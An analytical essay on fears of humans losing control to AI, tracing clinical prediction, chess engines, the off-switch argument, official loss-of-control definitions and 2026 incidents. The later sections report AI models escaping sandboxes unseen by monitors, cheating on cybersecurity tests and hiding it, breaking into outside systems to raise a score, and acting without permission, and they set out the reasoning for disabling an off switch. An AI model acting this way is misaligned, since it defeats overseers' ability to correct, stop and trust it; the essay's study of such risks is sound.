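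Meehl accepted that a clinician would sometimes be right to overrule a formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. But real exceptions are hard to recognise. Suppose that a formula choosing between two diagnoses is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a clinician overrules it in 20. The clinician improves the result only if the formula was wrong in more than 10 of those 20. A clinician who picked the 20 at random would correct about 6 errors and reverse about 14 right answers, and accuracy would fall to 62%. A better formula makes fewer errors, so the clinician has to be more selective about overruling it.

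This research is the best early case for letting a formula decide. It is much stronger evidence than Joy's essay, which starts from the premise that machines would get better results, because these researchers measured the results. But prediction is only one step of a decision. A formula may predict which prisoners will reoffend, but that prediction doesn't determine how much risk justifies keeping somebody in prison. And in nearly half of the studies that Grove and colleagues combined, people could have kept making the decision with little loss of accuracy.

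Clinicians' response to Meehl's book is also a problem for the drift argument, which assumes that people hand over decisions once machines make better ones. Most clinicians did not hand them over, and three decades after the book appeared, Meehl was still complaining that it had done little to change how they worked.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess players found the evidence harder to ignore because they kept losing to computers. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer during the game. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov said the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation, which is plausible, though two short matches aren't enough to prove it.

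In 2005 an online chess tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In a 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a machine had mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine. The story became a popular argument that people and AI will do best together, though it describes only one tournament.

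People rarely give evidence for the common claim that chess programs, known as engines, later became so strong that the human partner was useless, and some evidence points the other way. In a 2014 tournament, according to Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable* (2016), human-computer teams won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. That suggests people still added something 17 years after Deep Blue, but the totals mean little without the number of entrants of each kind, and some entrants may have had faster computers. A fair test would run the same engine on the same hardware with and without a human, over many games. Open tournaments could not do this because entrants brought their own equipment.

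Ratings give indirect evidence. By 2017 the top engines had ratings at least 500 points above those of the best humans, although the two groups seldom play each other, which makes the comparison rough. In the Elo rating system, a player who is d points weaker than an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. With d = 500 that is about 0.05, or 5 points from 100 games. Someone so far behind will seldom be right to overrule the engine, for the same reason as the clinician with a good formula. But Cramton and Stephen were much weaker than their engines too, and they could still contribute by choosing which engine to believe.

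The international federation for correspondence chess allows players to use engines, and almost all games at the highest level now end in draws. The humans may add nothing, or they may add a little but play is already so good that it doesn't change the result.

People lost another role, supplying chess knowledge, in December 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. It won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading engine that its programmers had built with human chess knowledge, although Stockfish's supporters objected to the match conditions. On this evidence, a human probably adds very little to a top engine in an ordinary game, but the public results don't establish that the human adds nothing.

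People kept playing chess after computers became better at it. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, and large audiences watch grandmasters even though a chess program on a phone could beat them. Tournaments protect these contests by banning computer assistance. Chess can survive in this way because spectators care that a human chose the moves, but hardly anyone cares whether a human prepared a tax return.

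### What carries over to general AI

The findings about practice and attention should carry over best, because they concern people more than any particular machine. They may even understate the problem. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, whereas someone reading an AI summary of a long document can often check it only against the document itself, which the summary was supposed to save them from reading. Offices also rarely have anything like the airlines' simulator training. According to Communications of the ACM, generative AI can produce plausible but false output, and very little is known about how handing over parts of a job will affect people's thinking skills. Researchers have since run experiments on whether people check the output of language models.

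The results from psychology and chess apply to some tasks more than others. Grove and colleagues could compare formulas with clinicians only because somebody eventually learned what had happened to the patients. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of practice games. In tasks with these features, the human contribution may well shrink as it did in chess, which is roughly what Licklider expected of intellectual work in general. There is no agreed way to score a company's strategy or a child's upbringing, so it would be much harder to show that a machine made better decisions about them, and people could hand over those decisions without ever knowing whether they should have.

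### The moral crumple zone

Someone who has lost effective control of a decision may still take the blame for it. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argued that the human in a complex automated system may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the person inside, this one protects the system at the human's expense.

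Air France 447 was one of Elish's examples. The airline and Airbus both denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A French court acquitted them in 2023. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, holding them "solely and entirely responsible", and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. The presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). The case shows that blame can shift away from the nearest human, but the families waited 17 years for that ruling, and few people whose work goes wrong will have the circumstances examined in as much detail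 as in the court's 400-page judgment.

Office workers can easily be put in the same position. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. How much control this gives the senior engineers depends largely on how much time they have to read the changes. Without enough time, they may only take the blame for mistakes.

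## From "the smarter will rule" to a definition of loss of control, 1988–2026

Autopilots, diagnostic formulas and chess engines each did one thing well. The most popular argument for the fear is about machines that do nearly everything better than people, and it has two premises:

1. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
2. The more intelligent control the less intelligent.

If both premises are true, machines will control people, or discard them once they are no longer useful. The usual support for the first premise comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing. In a passage from the 1960s that the philosopher Luciano Floridi quotes in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a still better machine, and so on,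 in an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The second premise concerns that proviso, and most of the dispute since has been about it.

### Marsupials, gorillas and babies

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put dates on the first premise. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the computing power of the human retina, scaled it up to the whole brain, and got about 10 trillion calculations per second. He thought supercomputers would reach that figure by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. He expected that machines would then carry human culture forward without human bodies.

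Moravec's later book *Robot* (1999) explained how people might lose out, in a passage that Joy's essay made famous. When a land bridge joined the Americas, Moravec wrote, placental mammals from the north wiped out almost all the marsupials of the south. In a completely free market, robots would likewise bid against one another for energy, land and materials until people could no longer afford to live. The robots would win by being more productive, which isn't quite the same as being more intelligent, and they could do so without giving orders or wishing people harm. Moravec conceded that real markets are not completely free, so governments could tax the robots and support people comfortably, perhaps for a long time. The biology is less clear than he suggested, because some of the southern marsupials' relatives seem to have been in decline before their northern rivals arrived.

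In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. The comparison shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that means it no harm, since people who clear a forest for farmland are mostly not thinking about gorillas.

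The gorilla comparison is weaker evidence that intelligence is what gave humans control. People with brains about the size of ours have lived for some 200,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they were little threat to gorillas. That changed with guns, roads, farms and a population in the billions, all of which depended on knowledge built up over many generations. An unarmed person who meets a gorilla in a forest still has no control over it. Gorillas also had no part in designing humans, whereas people choose how to train an AI system and can test it before they use it.

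The point about accumulated knowledge also supports Russell's argument, though, because machines may accumulate knowledge faster than people. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, emphasizes that thousands of copies of one digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost at once, which people can't do. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about such dangers, has compared people living with a more intelligent AI to chickens living with people.

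Hinton also asks how many cases there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The one he offers is a baby, whose crying controls its mother, and in 2025 he proposed that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct. One good counterexample refutes the second premise as a general law, and politics has many more, since physicists and generals take instructions from elected politicians who may be less clever than they are. The baby has control because its mother cares about it, and the government has control because it can dismiss a general and appoint another. So whether the less intelligent party stays in control depends on what the more intelligent one is disposed to do and whether anyone can replace it. An AI could be disposed to resist control or be impossible to replace, but comparing intelligence alone isn't enough to predict who will be in control.

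### Those who welcome successors

Some people accept the whole argument without fearing its conclusion. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which machines learn from rewards), gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023 and defended the same view in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that nobody can decide on behalf of all humanity how the world should go, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will inevitably gain resources and power. Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will succeed present-day humanity, and suggests that people could take pride in the machines as their offspring. Moravec felt much the same, and thought people should give their "mind children" every advantage and then bow out.

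Sutton's last step repeats the second premise and adds "over time". Even if it is true, something inevitable can still be bad. Death is inevitable, for example, and most people want to delay it. The comparison with offspring is also more reassuring than it should be, because parents can usually expect their children to care about some of the same things, and children don't normally displace their parents while they are alive. It is also possible that the successors would have no experiences, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared a world full of such machines to a Disneyland with no children.

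The view is partly right, however. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans, and if a machine could suffer or flourish, it would be wrong to ignore its interests merely because it wasn't human. Its interests should then count along with everyone else's, but that wouldn't justify letting it replace anybody.

A cruder form of the fear, that AI will come to regard humans as unintelligent and therefore not worth keeping, involves the same confusion of fact and value. Whether machines will outthink people is a factual question, and answering it doesn't settle the moral question of whether people would then be worth less. Few would say that a grandmother with dementia is worth less than she was, or that Kasparov mattered less on the day he lost to Deep Blue. An AI system that discarded people for being slow would be following a bad moral principle,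 however intelligent it was.

People's worth would not protect them. Nor would it help much if AI didn't look down on them, since it might have no opinion of them at all. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to that facing ants when engineers who don't hate them are about to flood their valley for a hydroelectric scheme.

Academic writing also often portrays AI as human-like. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as a threat to human existence and found that many treated humans and machines as rivals. Several tied the danger to consciousness or feeling, and one assumed that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. Their criticism is fair, but the review left out books, where Russell and Bostrom made their best-known arguments, and those arguments do not depend on a machine that fears death.

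### Thinking and wanting

Floridi's essay rejects the first premise, describing "true AI" as utterly implausible. Its example of actual AI is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because it had learned to repeat its users' abuse. This objection is much less convincing now. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics that year, working largely alone on one of them to finish a calculation that physicists had given up on. Such a system may still understand nothing, as Floridi could argue, but a machine that could outplan people would be just as hard to control without understanding.

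The psychologist Steven Pinker has a better objection. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he criticises people who treat intelligence as a single substance that gives its owner more power the more of it there is. A system may be far better than people at algebra and worse at unblocking a sink, so there may be no single moment when machines as a whole become "more intelligent". This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on one number, as Moravec's does. But a system could be hard to control without being better than people overall, if it excelled at a few relevant things, such as planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software.

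Pinker's other objection is that being clever is different from wanting something. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in their 2019 essay "Don't Fear the Terminator". The human urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social primates, among whom high rank helped an animal leave descendants, and machines have no such history. LeCun often points out that even among people, those who most want power are seldom the cleverest.

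This seems right, though incomplete, and it refutes the second premise as most people state it. A system's goals depend on how people build and train it, and greater intelligence does not by itself add a wish to rule. Language models complicate this because they learn from text that social primates wrote.

### The coffee and the off switch

Bostrom and Russell agree with all of that. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. But they reply that a wish to dominate isn't necessary, because some things are useful for nearly every goal. A system with more money, computing power or time can usually get more of whatever it is pursuing, and it gets none if somebody switches it off first. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

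Suppose a robot always delivers the coffee unless somebody switches it off on the way, which happens 5% of the time. It succeeds in 95% of attempts. If it could disable the switch at the start, with a 1% risk of breaking itself, it would succeed in 99%. A system that picks the plan with the best chance of success will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear or ambition.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally in 2021 that, in certain simplified environments, most possible goals give a system reason to keep its options open. If switching off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves nine others within reach, a system with a randomly chosen favourite outcome will have reason to stay on nine times out of ten. Developers don't pick goals at random, and Turner has since cautioned against reading the theorem as a prediction about the AI systems that companies train.

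When LeCun and Russell argued about this in public in 2019, LeCun replied that competent designers would add safeguards to the robot's objective and correct it when something went wrong. The difficulty is that a system may have reason to resist correction too, since a robot with a new goal will not fetch the coffee either. Russell prefers to make the machine uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, works this out mathematically. Imagine that the robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20, and that the owner knows which. The robot has three choices:

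- Go ahead regardless: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the robot aims only to benefit its owner, it does best by leaving the switch alone, because the owner will switch it off only when the plan is bad. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain that the plan is good. It also depends on the owner being able to tell good plans from bad ones. An owner who decided by tossing a coin would lower the value of the third choice to −1, and the robot would do better to ignore him. The imaginary loan officer who catches only 5% of the AI's errors is not much better than a coin toss.

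The argument about the off switch is much stronger than the one about gorillas, but it is also conditional. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that resources and continued operation could be useful to a system for many purposes, but point out that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. A system with a small task and a short deadline gains little from disabling anything. One whose training punished such behaviour heavily enough may never try it. A system with a reason to resist people may also be unable to do so. They add that anyone claiming that AI could cause extinction has to explain much more, including why people all over the world would fail to intervene, adapt or survive.

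What remains of the popular argument is roughly that a system may well stop people from interfering if it is able to and its goal conflicts with what they want. Intelligence could give it that ability, but the conflicting goal has to come from something else.

### What counts as loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control have taken roughly this form, and none of the main ones requires a machine to be more intelligent than people. The most widely cited definition is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It applies the term to scenarios in which at least one general-purpose AI system comes to operate "outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

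The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps AI companies comply with EU law. It defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this as one of four risks that companies under the code must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

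The two definitions differ most over permanence. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU code does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible, while the safety report's definition makes it at least very hard to undo. An AI agent that ignored every command for an afternoon, until engineers unplugged the servers, might therefore count under the code but would not under the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". At the other extreme, a bill that two American senators introduced in 2025 includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, it would cover a chatbot that answered in French when asked for English.

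Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms. They propose three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. They reserve "strict" loss of control for permanent disasters such as human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) finds a similar division in the safety report's wording, between a loss that is extremely costly to reverse and one that is impossible to reverse. It draws this distinction because a government would prepare quite differently for each.

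The safety report also names three factors that would have to come together first. Combined with its definition, they give five conditions for a real case:

- Capability: the system has abilities that could undermine human control, such as making long plans, deceiving people, avoiding oversight, or copying itself to other computers.
- Propensity: it tends to use those abilities against people's intentions, either because somebody tells it to or because its training gave it a goal that nobody intended.
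- Opportunity: people have deployed it somewhere that gives it enough access and permission to do harm.
- Escape: it is in fact operating outside everyone's control, and not only outside its user's.
- Persistence: getting control back is extremely costly or impossible.

The list of abilities is also a fair answer to Pinker, since it replaces a single quantity, intelligence, with several that researchers can test separately. An unintended goal can be harmless. The safety report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

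These conditions leave out some ways of losing control. The safety report sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so much that their own control weakens, which is similar to gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts so much. The Singapore document notes that people could also give control away deliberately, by releasing highly independent systems. The copilot slogan covers all of these, so a low risk on the five conditions would not make the popular fear groundless.

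### What models can do, and what they tend to do

In February 2026 the safety report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. It said the systems could not yet work independently for long and usually failed or got caught when they misbehaved in laboratory tests, but its judgement soon became outdated.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) explains that developers can't yet guarantee how AI agents will behave, so they rely on monitors to stop an agent before it does harm. The monitor is typically another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the underlying study, found that many of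 the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

One of those properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that without writing down any steps a monitor could check, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could manage only six-minute problems.

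In another test, the researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. No earlier model had reached 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex steps.

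All this is evidence of what the model can do, but little evidence of what it tends to do, since it was following instructions. Anthropic came closer to measuring that tendency when it gave its own models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could complete most of the tasks only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, Help Net Security reports, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

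The two sandboxes were different, so the 45% and 3.1% figures should not be compared directly. Still, the model that was best at escaping when researchers told it to was also one of the least likely to escape without being told. Pinker and LeCun would expect this, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that smarter machines are bound to be more rebellious. One serious reason to doubt the low figure is that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 indicated more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

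AISI found no simple link between ability and bad behaviour either. It gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, ran each model 475 times, and counted how often it broke the rules or took a forbidden shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI treats the figures as lower bounds because its checks may have missed some cases. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, and that the institute thinks training matters more than raw ability. Five models are too few to rule out a trend, and the safety report cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit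 mistakes in the feedback they get.

Training can also make a newer model worse. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without permission (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, 2026, quoting the Wall Street Journal). Propensity seems to go up and down with each round of training, while capability mostly goes up. That isn't very reassuring, because a developer has to get propensity right every time.

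### Three incidents

By the summer of 2026 some of this behaviour had extended beyond the tests. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Propensity and opportunity both contributed. Nobody had authorised the model's actions, but AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off.

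In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got out of their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score on a test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly set up, made this the subject of its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In it, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are the first three of the five conditions. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety either.

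Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling this incident a "loss of human control". In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she attributes the incident to a faulty reward on a task that people had directed the AI to do and given it the access to do. She is right that the incident is no evidence that a machine wanted freedom. OpenAI had told the models to attack things and had reduced their tendency to refuse. But nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and a faulty reward is a common way for a system to acquire a goal that nobody intended. The phrase is wrong because people stopped the models and recovered control, not because the reward was faulty. The incident looks like a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

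The third incident bears most directly on whether people can take control back. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search for information offline reached the internet and sent an outside chatbot a trial question and then 18 requests for help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic stop did not work, and that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI had assumed the model could not get online, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. After the run ended, the company paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

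OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. After the Hugging Face breach, it had kept a few connections open for services such as record-keeping. When OpenAI had its own AI agents look for weaknesses in these services, they found some in almost every one, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company no longer relies on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. These measures limit opportunity, the condition that people can change most directly, although an agent with no access to anything is not much use as an assistant.

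*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI introduced a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is much faster than two and a half hours, but it shortens only one of the three delays that Wiener identified. The 35 seconds begin after a person or a monitor has noticed the problem and decided to act, and AISI's results suggest that noticing is getting harder.

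No system in these incidents met the fifth condition, persistence. They all ran on computers that their developers or testers could shut down. A central stop depends on this and would not affect a copy running on someone else's machines. The safety report found in February that models could not yet reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves and keep running, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing power. Of the abilities the report lists, this one would probably do the most to turn an incident into a loss of control.

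## How open letters, politicians and the press state the fear, 2014–2026

People know the fear from open letters, speeches and news reports, and hardly any have seen it stated as five conditions. Their writers want attention and seldom specify whether AI will direct people, make them obsolete, or do either one permanently.

### From Hawking to the extinction statement

The best-known early warning came in December 2014, when the BBC asked Stephen Hawking about his new speech software, which learned from his past writing and suggested the word he might want next. Hawking replied that primitive AI had proved very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, and people, who evolve slowly, could not compete. He was predicting that people would become permanently obsolete. He didn't suggest that machines would give anyone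 orders, or explain why people would have to compete with machines.

An article for the World Economic Forum (2014) that month came closer to the fear that AI will direct people. Its author worried about people delegating responsibility to machines, and quoted the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In 1967 Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future, but wanted many people to think about the dangers before they arose.

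*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, describes a similar change in the New York Times. They paid online workers to rate paragraphs about AI published from 1986 to 2016 as optimistic or pessimistic, and to mark particular hopes and fears. Coverage rose sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, but worries about losing control of AI and about its effect on work grew toward the end of that period. The study covers only one newspaper and doesn't show whether reporters were leading public opinion or following it.

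In March 2023 *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter states the fear in four questions. Should people let machines flood them with propaganda? Should they automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of their civilisation? The second and third questions are about obsolescence. Only the last is about control, and it doesn't specify that the loss would be permanent. Because these are questions, the signatories did not have to say how likely any of the outcomes was. The letter collected more than 31,000 signatures, but no major lab paused.

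Two months later another American nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a much shorter warning. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the technology. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers said that people found the most severe risks difficult to raise and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

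The sentence is about extinction, which is permanent, but it does not imply that AI will direct people or make them useless. Someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it, and so could someone who expected a machine revolt. This vagueness helped unite the signatories, but it also makes the statement poor evidence that they shared the popular fear.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis and colleagues note. But when the researcher Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) reported that catastrophe scenarios looked increasingly far-fetched to a public that had got used to the limits of real AI tools. By then Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, was putting billions into his own AI company.

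### A prohibition and a "race to replace"

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, goes well beyond the institute's earlier call for a pause. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

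A note above the statement lists the harms that worried its organisers: "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, risks to national security, and possible extinction. This list finally covers nearly all of the popular fear. It names obsolescence, it includes AI directing people under "disempowerment", and at least one of its harms, extinction, would be permanent. The note is only context for the sentence that people signed, which mentions safety, control and public support but not jobs.

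Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) noted the mix of signatories, which included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that their reasons also differed. The actor Stephen Fry feared a power that people could neither understand nor control, while Prince Harry wanted AI to serve humanity, not replace it. Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. The prohibition might last two years or forever, because nobody defined how broad the scientific agreement had to be or who would measure it. The institute's site lists some 134,000 signatures.

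Many of the same people signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) the following March. One signatory was Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The declaration describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. AI would then come to direct people by replacing them, because people who lose decision-making jobs no longer make those decisions. In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, issued a statement only about the economy. They warned of change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in far less time, according to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*.

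### From copilots to agents

Companies described AI to customers in much more reassuring terms, as an assistant. GitHub introduced Copilot in 2021 as an "AI pair programmer". Microsoft, which owns GitHub, launched a version for its office software as "your copilot for work" on 16 March 2023, six days before the date on the open letter that raised the prospect of AI minds replacing people.

As agents arrived, companies began offering to do a person's work rather than just help with it. In October 2024 Microsoft described agents as the new apps, and kept the name Copilot for the personal assistant through which people would use them. Its 2025 Work Trend Index, a yearly report on office life, set out three phases: first each employee has an assistant, then agents join teams as digital colleagues, and finally agents run whole business processes while people set the direction and check in as needed.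 Microsoft calls an employee who manages agents an "agent boss".

A few sellers promoted AI as a replacement for workers instead of reassuring people. In late 2024 the startup Artisan, which sells an AI sales agent, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans".

The phrase "agent boss" keeps the central idea of "copilot", that the user is in charge, while the user's part in the work shrinks. By Microsoft's last phase, the employee is close to the position the imaginary loan officer ended up in, and the grander title does not restore effective control.

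Assistants also need more trust as they become more useful. When OpenAI demonstrated a chatty voice assistant in May 2024, Axios observed that users would have to entrust it with their work and personal lives for it to fulfil its potential. Two years later Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with his earlier statements that entire classes of jobs would go away, and with a 2017 blog post in which he argued that humanity's best hope was to merge with its machines. Altman may have changed his mind since then, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer the newer wording, because it sells labour-saving software.

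### The hammer company

In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* explained gradual disempowerment to a general audience, starting from the assistants that technology companies seem to release almost daily. Its main example is a fictional manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose owner has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to dismiss anyone. When a technology company starts selling Hammer Bots, which make hammers faster, run the office and work around the clock, a competitor buys them. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner has to replace the staff or go out of business.

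If the same thing happens in every company and every job, people forget how to do the work. They can then no longer understand the AI's decisions or push back against them, and end up as thoughtless "approvers". The report therefore makes all three claims and connects them, arguing that obsolescence leads to AI directing people and that the loss of skill makes this hard to reverse. Jan Kulveit, who helped develop the theory, adds that governments now need citizens to pay taxes and fight. He compares a state that no longer needed them to today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they can do without most people's taxes.

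The story is most convincing about people becoming obsolete, since nobody in it has to want that result. Butler made the same point about competition in *Erewhon*. The story is less convincing about machines directing people. After the last worker leaves, the owner still owns the factory and can close it, so machines take charge only if the owner can no longer follow what they are doing. The bots in the story also never make mistakes, yet the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell goes on to ask who will fix things when something goes wrong. Lost skills matter little unless the bots can make mistakes.

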